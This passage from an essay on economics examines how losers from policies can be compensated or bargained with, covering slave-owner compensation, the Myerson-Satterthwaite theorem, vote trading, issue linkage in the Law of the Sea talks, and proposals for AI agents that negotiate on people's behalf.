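Part of the reason is that the programme reached so few of the people who lost. Workers had to apply and show a link between imports and their lay-offs. A waiter who lost his job because laid-off factory workers had stopped eating out did not qualify. Those who qualified could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but critics long doubted that retraining did much good. To test its effect, Benjamin Hyman, in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), used the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. Workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose applications failed. The help seems to have been worthwhile, but too few people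 received it to compensate the areas that lost.

### Who can hold the powerful to a bargain?

A court can order Ann to pay Cem, but it can't order Congress to keep a programme that Congress has the right to end. Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), describes this lack of enforcement as a general obstacle to political bargains. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people with clear property rights and no bargaining costs will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain, and use payments to divide it. A political version would predict that even a selfish ruler chooses the best policies, because he can take a share of the larger total. Acemoglu argues that such bargains need enforcement, and that no outside party can enforce a bargain against whoever holds power.

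Suppose a king earns 10 a year from a trading monopoly. Opening the trade to everyone would cost him the 10 and earn the merchants 25, so they could pay him 15 a year and both sides would gain. But if the king keeps his army, he can let the merchants invest and then seize all 25. If he gives up the army to reassure them, they can stop paying him. One large payment in advance would not help much, because the merchants don't yet have the money, and a king with an army could take it and restore the monopoly. So the monopoly may survive even though everyone could do better without it. An AI more powerful than any government would have the same problem as a king with an army if it promised compensation, because nobody could force it to pay.

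A laboratory experiment described in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument. Groups reached better outcomes when the players had more ways to commit themselves, even when using those ways required redistributing political power. Governments keep many promises that no court could enforce, often because they want people to believe their later promises. A state that borrows regularly has good reason to repay its debts, but much less reason to be generous to laid-off workers it will never need again.

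### Britain's payment to slave owners

Britain paid its slave owners all the compensation it had promised them. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 ended slavery in most British colonies and set aside £20 million for the owners, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing. Most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for up to 45 hours a week. Parliament had planned for this to last up to six years, but it ended in 1838.

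The scheme was better administered than Trade Adjustment Assistance. Colonial registers already listed the enslaved people and their owners, and officials based compensation rates on the prices of enslaved people sold between 1822 and 1830. Owners were paid only after their colony had passed satisfactory laws to carry out abolition, which solved the commitment problem from the government's side. The government borrowed most of the money. The enslaved people received nothing, and some of their descendants were among the British taxpayers who finished paying off the debt in 2015.

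The cash came to a little under half of the estimated market value of the people freed. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated in 1974 that the apprentices' unpaid labour was worth roughly as much to the owners as the cash. If that is right, the people being freed provided about half of the owners' compensation through their own labour.

Defenders of the payment argue that it was needed to end slavery peacefully, because many owners and their allies sat in Parliament and the colonial assemblies could obstruct a law they hated. The United States shows what the alternative might have cost. Claudia Goldin put the market value of the people enslaved there in 1860 at about $2.7 billion, and she and Frank Lewis later estimated the direct costs of the Civil War at $6.6 billion. The war also killed more than 600,000 people. On those figures, buying everyone's freedom would have cost far less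 than the war. But owners had to be willing to sell, and when Abraham Lincoln offered to pay for emancipation in Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, his supporters there could not find enough votes to pass it.

An owner did not deserve the money merely because his cooperation was worth buying. A person who has to return a stolen horse can't charge for it, and may owe the true owner for the work the horse has done. By the same reasoning, the owners owed decades of wages. Payment can also encourage the wrong it is supposed to end, because people who expect a buyout have a reason to keep what they have or acquire more. Something similar happened when a United Nations scheme gave factories valuable credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as waste in the manufacture of a refrigerant. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants had produced more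 of the gas when they could claim credits than when they could not.

In his *Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill called slavery an iniquity, but argued that a state which had legalised it for generations would commit "another wrong" by abolishing slavery without compensating the owners. This argument has some force, because some claimants had inherited small shares or lent money in reliance on the law, and it is fair to ask why they should bear the whole cost of a national crime. But if the state owed anything to people who had relied on its laws, it owed more to the people those laws had deprived of their freedom. The need to win the owners' cooperation may justify paying them, but it can't justify paying nothing to the people they had enslaved.

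Parliament could have outvoted the owners, but under a unanimity rule that takes slavery as the status quo, it would have had to pay every owner his full reservation price. Under such a rule, the money also normally comes from the winners, who in this case were the enslaved and owned almost nothing. Haitians, for example, had freed themselves by revolution, but in 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs from them for the former colonists in return for recognising Haiti's independence.

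A group can avoid paying slaveowners to accept abolition by measuring gains and losses from a starting point where nobody owns anybody. The owners would then need the consent of the people they want to enslave. But the owners would also veto that starting point, so the group has to decide which advantages are wrongful before it applies the unanimity rule, and it can't make that decision unanimously.

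## Finding out what each person would accept

British officials could use records of past sales to set the slave owners' compensation. Most losses leave no such records, and the people who bear them have a reason to exaggerate. Cem would accept 6 or more to consent to project X, and Ann would pay up to 10. If each knows only their own limit, they may never agree on a price, even though any sum between 6 and 10 would suit both.

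Economists who expect people to strike such deals often cite the Coase theorem. If rights are clear, and bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, the theorem implies that the same projects go ahead whoever has the right to decide, though that right affects who pays whom. Suppose, leaving Ben aside, that X is worth 10 to Ann and costs Cem 6. If Cem has a veto, Ann pays him and X goes ahead. If Ann may build without asking, she would refuse the 6 or less that Cem would offer her to stop, and X still goes ahead. If X cost Cem 12, it would fail in both cases. With a veto, he would refuse the 10 or less that Ann would offer, and without one he would pay her, say, 11 to give up the project.

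For this to work, Cem must value his loss at the same amount whether he is paid to accept it or pays to prevent it. Both sides must also know enough about each other to find a price. In practice, both conditions often fail.

### Why people ask more than they would pay

Suppose a woman's well-being equals her number of quiet nights a week multiplied by her number of coins. With 2 quiet nights and 12 coins, she scores 24. She would pay up to 6 coins for 2 more quiet nights, because 4 nights and 6 coins also score 24. But if she starts with 4 quiet nights and 12 coins, she scores 48, and she would need 12 more coins to give up 2 of the nights. She is consistent, yet she asks twice as much to give up 2 quiet nights as she would pay to gain them.

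In *Non-monetary Valuation*, Lozada (2022) finds that the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept as compensation tends to be larger for bigger changes. Wealth matters too, because it limits what people can pay but not what they can ask. Lozada therefore prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". He gives the example of poor residents of "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of Louisiana, who live there because they lack money, not because they mind pollution less than other people do.

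The gap is wider because people tend to judge a change from where they are now and to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds that losses weigh about 1.96 times as much as gains on average.

Researchers have also measured the gap directly by comparing what people would pay for a good with what they would accept to go without it. Across many kinds of goods, the amount people would accept averages 3.28 times the amount they would pay. The ratio is 5.09 for health and safety and 6.23 for environmental goods. A later analysis of healthcare alone found lower ratios, between about 1.6 and 1.9, with a wider gap among people on low incomes. The gap is smaller for ordinary private goods and for people who have experience trading the good.

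Suppose 6 were only what Cem would pay to stop X. At the average ratio, he would ask for almost 20 to accept it, but Ann and Ben together gain only 14, so X fails. If X already existed, the 6 Cem would pay would not be enough to persuade Ann and Ben to give it up. The status quo remains in both cases, contrary to the Coase theorem. The ratio is highest for shared goods such as clean air and landscapes, where a project is likely to need many people's consent.

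### Two people with hidden prices

Even people with a single, stable price have a reason to hide it. Suppose Ann wants Cem's consent to a small project. Her gain and his loss could each be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no voluntary procedure can then ensure that the project goes ahead whenever Ann's gain exceeds Cem's loss, unless an outsider adds money.

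Suppose Ann and Cem each write down a price at the same time. If Ann's offer is at least as high as Cem's demand, the project goes ahead and she pays him the midpoint. If both wrote down their true figures, every worthwhile project would pass. But Cem can raise the midpoint by demanding more than his loss, and Ann can lower it by offering less than her gain. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far each should depart from the true figure, given that the other is doing the same. Cem should demand two thirds of his loss plus 1/4, and Ann should offer two thirds of her gain plus 1/12. If his loss is 0.3, he demands 0.45. If her gain is 0.5, she offers about 0.42, so the project fails even though it would have made them 0.2 better off in total.

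When both bargain in this way, the project goes ahead only if Ann's gain exceeds Cem's loss by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*). The integral from 0 to 1, which covers every worthwhile project, is 1/6. The integral from 1/4 to 1, which covers the projects that go ahead, is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible gain. Ann and Cem miss nearly half of the worthwhile projects, but these have the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure does better on average, however many rounds of haggling it allows.

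To cover every procedure at once, they imagined a mediator who asks both people for their true figures and then bargains for each of them exactly as that person would have done. If Cem could gain by lying to this mediator, he could also have gained by bargaining differently. So a mediator who makes honesty worthwhile can achieve whatever people can achieve by bargaining, and the remaining question is how much it takes to make honesty worthwhile.

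A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, calculates how much outside money it would take to get honest answers from both people. Suppose the project goes ahead whenever it is worthwhile. If Ann's gain is *v*, the chance that it exceeds Cem's loss is also *v*. She could pretend that her gain was slightly smaller, so she must earn at least as much by being honest. Her expected profit must therefore rise at the rate *v* as her gain rises, which makes it at least *v*²/2, or 1/6 on average. By the same reasoning, Cem must also expect at least 1/6. Together they must expect at least 1/3, but the projects produce only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to provide at least another 1/6.

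The problem arises only when people are unsure whether a project is worthwhile. If everyone knew that Ann's gain was at least 0.6 and Cem's loss at most 0.5, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.55. The problem also shrinks when the same people settle many issues together, and in markets with many buyers and sellers, where someone who asks too much loses the sale to a competitor. Cem faces no such competition, because only he can sell his consent.

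### Could a rich AI pay for honesty?

An AI with enough money could provide the missing 1/6 by adapting a pricing rule that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe for a broker. Ann reports her gain to the AI and Cem reports his loss, and the project goes ahead if the reported gain exceeds the reported loss. Ann then pays the loss that Cem reported, and Cem receives the gain that Ann reported. If she reports 0.6 and he reports 0.4, Ann pays 0.4, Cem receives 0.6, and the AI adds the remaining 0.2. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each person's price depends only on what the other reports. A lie can only block a project that would have benefited the liar or force through one that leaves the liar worse off.

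This is an expensive way to rescue small deals. It adds only 5/192 to the average gain compared with the best procedure that needs no subsidy, so the AI pays 6.4 units for each extra unit of gain. Most of this money isn't wasted, since it goes to Ann and Cem, and a very rich AI might accept the expense.

Fraud is a bigger worry. If Ann reports a gain of 1 and Cem a loss of 0, she pays nothing and he receives 1. The AI pays all of it, six times what it would pay on average if both were honest. They could do this even with a harmful project. If the project is worth 0.1 to Ann and costs Cem 0.9, they lose 0.8 between them but collect 1 from the AI, so each ends up 0.1 ahead. Neither has a reason to break the pact, because reporting truthfully would not improve their own price.

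The AI could instead pay each pair a fixed 1/6 for taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this can be enough. Inflated reports would not increase this payment, but people could earn it by inventing projects. The AI would also have to know in advance how likely each possible gain and loss was.

A company that runs the bargaining system might prefer to take money out. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker who wants the largest profit should let a project go ahead only if the gap is at least 1/2. This rule would block three quarters of the worthwhile projects and lose half of the possible gain.

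### When many people have a veto

In larger groups, private information about what each person would accept can block even very good projects. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups in which everyone must agree and each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability of the group agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

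Suppose a wind farm would earn its developer 0.8 for each nearby resident, and each resident's loss is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. With 100 residents, the losses will almost certainly total about 50, and the developer can pay up to 80. If she offers everyone 0.8, each resident has an 80 percent chance of accepting. The chance that everyone accepts is 11 percent with ten residents and about one in five billion with a hundred.

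Asking the residents what they would really lose does not help. In a large group, one person's answer is very unlikely to decide whether the wind farm goes ahead, so each resident does best to claim a loss close to 1. The developer would then need nearly 100 to compensate them all. The smaller the group, the more a resident has to worry that an inflated claim will stop the project.

An AI could save the wind farm by adding 0.2 to each resident's payment, so that everyone receives 1, the largest possible loss. It could do this without knowing anyone's true loss, but it would have to know the largest loss anyone could suffer and be able to pay that sum to everyone, including people who lose almost nothing. This would not work if some residents would refuse any sum.

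It is easier to get people to be honest when no one has a veto. In *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) found that a large society can make the best decision about a shared good without outside money, because no single person can change the outcome by lying. But people who act together can still block that outcome.

### AI agents that bargain for everyone

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes that everyone have an AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains for them. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for letting diesel fumes into the street, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly band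 together and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect such AI agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all for very little money. An agent for each small Indian business that used CFCs could have found the Multilateral Fund and filed a claim, but the fund would still have had to work out which claims were true.

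The truck example works well because the truck can take many streets, so residents have a reason not to ask for too much and lose the fee to another street. A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on one street has no such alternative, and Krier recognises that one homeowner might demand an absurd sum. He proposes pooling the homeowners' agents. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that honesty is then "the smartest move", because overstating a minimum could make the deal fail and would not earn the homeowner more if it succeeded, since everyone receives the same price.

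This fails if every homeowner has a veto. Suppose three homeowners would accept no less than 2, 3 and 5, respectively. A common price that suits all three must be at least 5, so the developer pays 15 in total. If the third homeowner enters 7 instead, the developer must pay 21. If he can afford that, she gains 2 by lying. She risks losing the deal, but so did Cem when he demanded 0.45 for a loss of 0.3, and that was still his best choice.

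Krier's claim would hold if the developer needed only two of the three homeowners. The software could choose the two with the lowest figures and pay each of them 5, the third homeowner's figure. Neither could raise this price by exaggerating, and either would lose the sale by going above 5. This works only because the developer can do without any one of them, so none of the three has a veto.

A fixed price that nobody can influence would also make it safe to be honest. Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021), in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*, note that when two people trade a single item, only a fixed price makes honesty the best choice whatever the other person does. The AI's pricing rule above avoids this limit by adding outside money. For Ann and Cem's small project, a fixed price of 1/2 produces an average gain of 1/8, less than the 9/64 they could get by haggling. The developer's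 flat offer in the wind farm case was also a fixed price, and it almost certainly failed.

Krier also wants to discourage extreme demands. Homeowners who regularly make them would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim, and a group that vetoed a project would have to compensate the people who would have benefited from it. These measures would reduce bluffing, but they would also weaken the veto. At a tax rate of 1 percent a year, a homeowner who truly would not accept less than $10 million would pay $100,000 a year, the same as someone who claimed that price as a bluff. And if objectors must compensate those who would have benefited, residents have to pay to keep things as they are, rather than the developer having to pay for their consent. This might be a sensible way to get more housing built, but it is no longer a unanimity rule.

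Because agents could form coalitions quickly, they would help poor residents bargain with a large company, as Krier hopes, but they would also make it easier for people to coordinate false reports, like the ones Ann and Cem used to defraud the AI.

Krier accepts that his agents cannot decide who should start with which rights, and he leaves that to the law and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer might take a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash, and that people's reluctance to give things up would leave many rights with their original holders. He suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents for people with little money. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote instead of letting the highest bidder decide. That would protect the poor from being outbid, but a majority could then override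 Cem.

### What an agent knows about its client

An agent also has to find out what its own client wants. Shahidi and colleagues think this will be fairly easy when the client is selling a house and mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. It is much harder when the client is a buyer, who may care about the school, the commute, the garden and dozens of other things without being able to say how much each one matters. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's comment on their paper, replies that the difficulty is often that clients' preferences are vague or still changing. It suggests that agents could help people discover what they want. If so, an agent that questions Cem about project X may partly create the price it then reports.

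Once an agent knows its client's price, it has the same reasons as the client to hide it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices, and to bargain for longer than people do because an agent's time is less valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies however long the agents bargain, and the delay still harms the people waiting for the project.

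Krier suggests that agents could protect people's privacy with cryptography, such as proofs that confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. An agent might prove that Cem has asthma without handing over his medical file. But it could not prove how much money he would accept for breathing diesel fumes, because no document contains that figure.

### Experiments with AI negotiators

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) examines what happens when people choose their own AI negotiators. It uses results from many bargaining games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, took turns making offers. The games varied in how much each side lost through delay, what each side knew and how long the bargaining could last.

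Madmon and Tennenholtz then imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who each pick one of 13 models and want the best result for themselves. In the only stable outcome, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice earns an average of 0.047 and Bob 0.026, for a total of 0.073. If a platform limits them to a selection of Google's Gemini models, the total rises by 11 percent. If the platform instead recommends pairs of models and gives Alice and Bob vouchers when both follow its advice, the total rises by 30 percent. The vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original total.

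So Alice and Bob each choose sensibly and still get a poor joint result. The models in this data are now old, and newer ones may produce different numbers, but people will probably keep choosing agents that serve their own interests. The platform's vouchers are also a kind of side payment, made before the bargaining starts, and here they seem to be worth their cost.

Other experiments come closer to Ann and Cem's situation. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller each have a secret reservation price, and neither knows whether any price would suit them both. The researchers measure both how much each agent earns and what share of the possible gains the two achieve together, since neither agent can secure that share alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents with ideal bargainers and scores a late deal lower than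 the same deal made at once. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also tests whether agents reach the best outcome. It claims that honesty is always the best strategy only for single-item auctions, not for bargaining.

Better models may get closer to the ideal, but the ideal for Ann and Cem's small project is still 9/64, because the theorem already assumes that both people bargain perfectly. Perfect bargainers can also do worse than ordinary people. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) models people who think only a step or two ahead. Those who think one step ahead expect too much of the other side, so they make aggressive demands and miss more deals than perfect bargainers would. People who think two steps ahead expect too little, demand less and achieve more together than perfect bargainers. If two people of this second kind handed their bargaining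 to flawless AI agents, they would lose some of the deals they now make.

The theorem would not apply if an AI could work out Cem's price without asking him, perhaps from years of watching what he buys and avoids. If it knew that he would accept 6 for project X, it could arrange the deal every time. But an AI working for Ann could then offer him 6.01 and leave her almost the whole gain. People with small losses would suffer most from such predictions, because at present others cannot tell them apart from people with large losses and have to pay them more than they would accept. Under a unanimity rule, they could refuse to let the AI make the predictions.

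## Bundling issues so that each side gains on what it cares about most

Two people bargaining over a single project have to agree on a price, and both have reasons to misstate what they would accept. If they have several issues to settle, they can trade concessions instead of money.

Ann and Cem both gain from carrying out X and Y together because they disagree about which project matters more. X matters more than three times as much as Y to Ann (+10 against −3), but only three quarters as much to Cem (−6 against +8). Nobody has to know whether Ann's 10 represents more well-being than Cem's 8, because each person compares only their own gains and losses. If all of Cem's figures were a hundred times larger, he would still gain from the package. A package can include almost anything, including moral commitments and promises that depend on future events.

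### When no package works

If Y were worth only 5 to Cem, Ann could add a payment to the package, or the three could build a smaller X. If X were built at 60 percent of its planned size and its effects shrank in proportion, Ann would end up with 3, Ben with 4.4 and Cem with 1.4.

If Y were worth only 1.5 to Cem, changing the sizes would not help. He would need more than four units of Y to make up for each unit of X, and Ann would give up at most three and a third. X now matters more to Cem, relative to Y, than it does to Ann, so neither can offer the other a concession that involves little sacrifice.

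A general test applies when projects can be made larger or smaller and their effects add up. Each person gets a weight of zero or more, with at least one weight above zero, and a project's score is the weighted sum of everyone's gains and losses from it. Some mix of projects makes everyone better off exactly when, for every choice of weights, at least one project scores above zero. In the failed example, if Cem's weight is 2, Ann's is 1 and Ben's is 0, X scores 10 − 12 = −2 and Y scores −3 + 3 = 0. No mix of the two can score above zero with these weights, so no mix can benefit both Ann and Cem. When people can pay each other in money, only equal weights matter. X has an unweighted total of 8, so Ann could still buy Cem's consent to it.

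Many projects are all or nothing, which makes packages harder to find. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) consider a group in which each person has one favourite project and loses something from each of the others. A package of all the projects benefits everyone only if each person gains more from their favourite than they lose from the rest combined. In a group of three, if each person gains 3 from their favourite and loses 2 from each of the other two projects, everyone ends up with a net loss of 1. In a group of 100, if each person loses 1 from every project except their favourite, that favourite must be worth more than 99 to them.

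### Logrolling

Legislators often trade support across issues, as when one votes for a colleague's bridge and the colleague votes for her harbour. Americans call this logrolling. Buchanan and Tullock partly defend it in *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. An ordinary majority vote counts a passionate opponent and an almost indifferent supporter equally. If members can trade votes, the opponents can win over such supporters by backing them on something else.

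One example is a township of 100 farmers who pay for road repairs through a common tax. Only four or five farmers depend on each road, so every repair would fail in a separate vote. The farmers therefore promise to vote for each other's repairs. But each farmer needs only 50 others for a majority and can ignore what the repairs cost the remaining 49.

Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and all 100 farmers split the $1,000 cost of each repair equally, at $10 apiece. A repair is worth $150 to each of the five farmers on that road, or $750 in total, which is less than it costs. The farmers on 11 roads can form a majority of 55 and repair only their own roads. Every farmer then pays $110, but only those 55 get a repair worth $150 to them. The other 45 can then draw some of the majority into new deals. Buchanan and Tullock expect such bargains to overlap until every road gets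 repaired, at which point each farmer pays $200 for something worth $150.

Under a unanimity rule, the farmers would reject a package of all 20 repairs, because it would leave each of them $50 worse off. They would accept it if each repair were worth $250 to every farmer on that road. Buchanan and Tullock therefore blame the waste on the rule that "compels the minority to accept the decisions of the majority without compensation". They add that negotiating takes more time and effort as more people have to agree.

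### How profitable trades can hurt everyone

*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that a series of vote trades can leave every member worse off, even though each trade benefits the two people who make it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem decide six proposals by majority vote. The table gives Riker and Brams's figures for what each person gets if a proposal passes. If it fails, everyone gets 0.

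| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Ben | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Cem | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Each proposal has two supporters, so without trading all six pass and each person gains 2 overall. Ben hates Q and mildly likes P, while Cem hates P and mildly likes Q. Ben agrees to vote against P if Cem votes against Q, and both proposals now fail. Ben and Cem each give up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, but Ann, who liked both proposals, loses the 6 she would have gained from them. Ann and Ben then make the same kind of trade over R and S, as do Ann and Cem over T and U.

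| | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After Ben and Cem trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Ann and Ben trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After Ann and Cem trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six proposals have now failed, so everyone has 0 instead of 2. Each person gained 2 from each of their own two trades and lost 6 from the trade between the other two people. Ann could not have protected herself by refusing to trade, because Ben and Cem's first deal would still have left her with −4.

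Requiring a single unanimous vote on everything that will pass prevents this. If nothing will pass otherwise, all three accept the six proposals together and get 2 each. If the six proposals are already going ahead, Ann vetoes Ben and Cem's trade, and all three would reject the three trades as a package.

A veto on each separate proposal would not be enough, because each of the six has one opponent who would lose 4 and would block it. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) extended Riker and Brams's analysis to a unanimity rule and found that the paradox can occur there too. So people need to vote on the complete package, after they know everything it contains.

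### Does vote trading ever settle down?

Each trade changes which other trades are worth making, and Riker and Brams suspected that members might go on trading forever. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, proved that there is always a series of trades that leads to a point where nobody can gain from another trade, however many members and proposals there are.

Their proof gives each member a score, calculated by multiplying the number of votes the member holds on each proposal by how much that proposal matters to the member, then adding the results. When Ben swapped a vote on P, which matters 2 to him, for a vote on Q, which matters 4, his score rose by 2. If members trade only in pairs, and only votes that change a result, their scores can fall only a limited number of times. Scores also have a maximum because the number of votes is limited, so the trading has to stop.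 Groups of more than two can trade in circles, but they will almost surely stop eventually if every profitable trade has some chance of happening.

If the whole committee can make deals together, trading can stop only at a Pareto optimal result, because otherwise all the members would agree to change it. But this does not protect every member. Suppose that after their first trade Ben and Cem make another, in which Ben gets Cem's vote on R and Cem gets Ben's vote on U. Trading then stops, as Casella and Macé point out. Only S and T pass, which gives Ben and Cem 5 each and leaves Ann with −8. The result is Pareto optimal because any change that helped Ann would hurt Ben or Cem. It is also far outside the agreed set, and Ann would have blocked it if she had a veto.

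Casella and Palfrey (2017) also tested the theory in a laboratory, where 85 students traded votes in committees of five. In 76 percent of the rounds with two proposals and 64 percent of those with three, the students stopped at a point where no pair could gain from another trade. The individual trades fitted the theory less well, since only 17 to 26 percent of them immediately benefited both traders, though random trading would have produced 3 percent at most. The students often collected extra votes on the proposals that mattered most to them even when those votes changed nothing, perhaps as protection against later trades. The most common result was the one they would have reached without trading.

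### A limited number of strong claims

In the paradox, everyone knows how much each proposal matters to the others. If people keep this private, they can exaggerate how much a proposal matters to them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) found a way to remove most of the benefit of exaggerating when the same people face many decisions.

Suppose two people must choose between two options. Each prefers one of them, either strongly or weakly, and all the possibilities are equally likely. If they disagree, the choice should go to whoever cares more. Asking them does not help, because both will say that they care strongly, so they might as well toss a coin. But if they face two such decisions and each may claim a strong preference on only one, a person who cares strongly about one and weakly about the other has no reason to use the claim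 on the wrong one. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate that, when the two disagree and one cares more, linking the decisions reduces how often the person who cares less gets their way from half the time to a quarter.

When there are many decisions, each person must claim a strong preference as often as people normally have one, which in this example means on exactly half of the decisions. A person's real preferences will usually come close to that proportion, so they will have to misreport only a few. Using a strong claim on a minor decision leaves one fewer for a decision that matters.

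Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that if the others are as honest as the limits allow, each person does best to be equally honest. Honesty also secures a person nearly all of their expected gain whatever the others do. The share of false reports is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions reduces it to about a tenth. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a detail in the definition of near-honesty, but the theorem still holds. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for two bargainers in which the remaining loss shrinks exponentially.

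Bundling issues largely overcomes the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite found when a buyer and a seller each hide the price they would accept. If the two bargain over many items together, they can come close to making every worthwhile trade without outside money. Each can also keep the right to veto the whole package after seeing all the results, but not to veto individual trades.

The method requires decisions of the same kind whose stakes vary independently. Whoever sets the limits must also know in advance how often people care strongly. Suppose Cem has asthma and strongly opposes every project that produces diesel fumes. If he may claim strong opposition to only half of these projects, he has to either understate how much the other half would harm him or veto the whole package.

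Giving everyone a veto over the whole package works in a large population only if nobody ends up worse off. Each of the earlier policies gives 3 units to a random half of the world's people and takes 2 from the rest. After 400 of these policies, about 200,000 people would still have lost overall. In a package of about 1,200, the chance that even one person loses overall is only about 1 percent. As before, this holds only if losses fall at random.

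### Trading across issues in the Law of the Sea

Governments often find it hard to justify paying another country for its signature, so they trade concessions across issues instead. Scholars of international relations call this issue linkage. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that it can replace side payments when a deal on any single issue would favor one side too heavily. James Sebenius, who had worked with the American delegation to the Law of the Sea talks, wrote in 1983 that adding an issue can also prevent an agreement that would have been possible without it.

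Those talks, which ran from 1973 to 1982, produced a single treaty covering almost every use of the oceans. Many coastal countries wanted territorial waters of 12 nautical miles instead of the traditional three, and control of fish and oil out to 200 miles. The United States and the Soviet Union worried that a 12-mile limit would restrict their navies. More than 100 straits, including Gibraltar, could fall entirely within territorial waters, where submarines must travel on the surface and foreign aircraft have no right to fly. Developing countries wanted a share of the metals on the deep seabed, which only companies from rich countries could then mine.

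The treaty gave the coastal countries the 12-mile and 200-mile zones they wanted, and ships, submarines and aircraft free passage through the straits. It also created an international authority to control seabed mining and share the proceeds. Delegates had agreed not to vote while consensus was still possible. The treaty bans almost all reservations, which are statements that let a country join a treaty without accepting some of its terms.

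Even so, the United States claimed the parts of the package it wanted without accepting the part it disliked. The Reagan administration objected to the mining rules, which limited production and required companies to share their technology. The United States voted against the treaty in 1982, when the conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4. The following year, it claimed a 200-mile zone and declared that the treaty's rules on navigation were already customary law, which binds countries whether or not they join the treaty.

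Most other rich countries also held back until 1994, when a new agreement removed the production limits and compulsory technology sharing. Most then joined, but the United States did not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The developing countries had accepted free passage through straits in return for concessions on the seabed, and they got much less than the 1982 text had promised. They had no way to take back what they had given, like Cem when Ann pays him only after X is finished.

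### The costs of larger packages, and what an AI could do about them

Adding an issue to a deal can give more people a reason to object. Ann, Ben and Cem could settle X and Y among themselves, but if they added a dam, they would also need the consent of everyone in the valley. If an AI needed the consent of all humanity, everyone would have a veto from the start, but each new issue would still give more people something to lose. The AI could look for issues that harm few people, but it could not eliminate those people's losses.

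Issues also affect one another. Suppose X is a factory and Y is a park next to it. The park might be worth 8 to Cem on its own but only 5 beside the factory, so the package would leave him with −1. Casella and Palfrey, like Jackson and Sonnenschein, assume in their results that such effects do not occur. An AI that could predict these effects would help, but its errors would be harder to spot in larger packages.

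The number of possible packages doubles with each new project. Ten projects can form 1,023 packages, 20 more than a million, and 50 about a quadrillion. If people can adjust the size of each project, computers can search quite efficiently for a mix that suits everyone, even with very many projects. The search is much harder when projects are all-or-nothing, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Still, an AI could probably help most with this search, since negotiators usually consider only a handful of packages.

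A computer model helped in this way at the Law of the Sea talks. India proposed that mining companies pay $60 million for each site before starting work, and the United States wanted no such fee. *Getting to Yes* (Roger Fisher and William Ury, 1981) describes how a model of seabed mining built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed both positions. According to the model, a fee that large, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, but companies could afford a smaller one. The model helped because both sides came to accept it as objective. But it dealt with the costs of mining, which engineers can estimate. An AI searching for packages acceptable to billions of people would need to know what each person stood to gain or lose, and people would still have reasons to mislead it.

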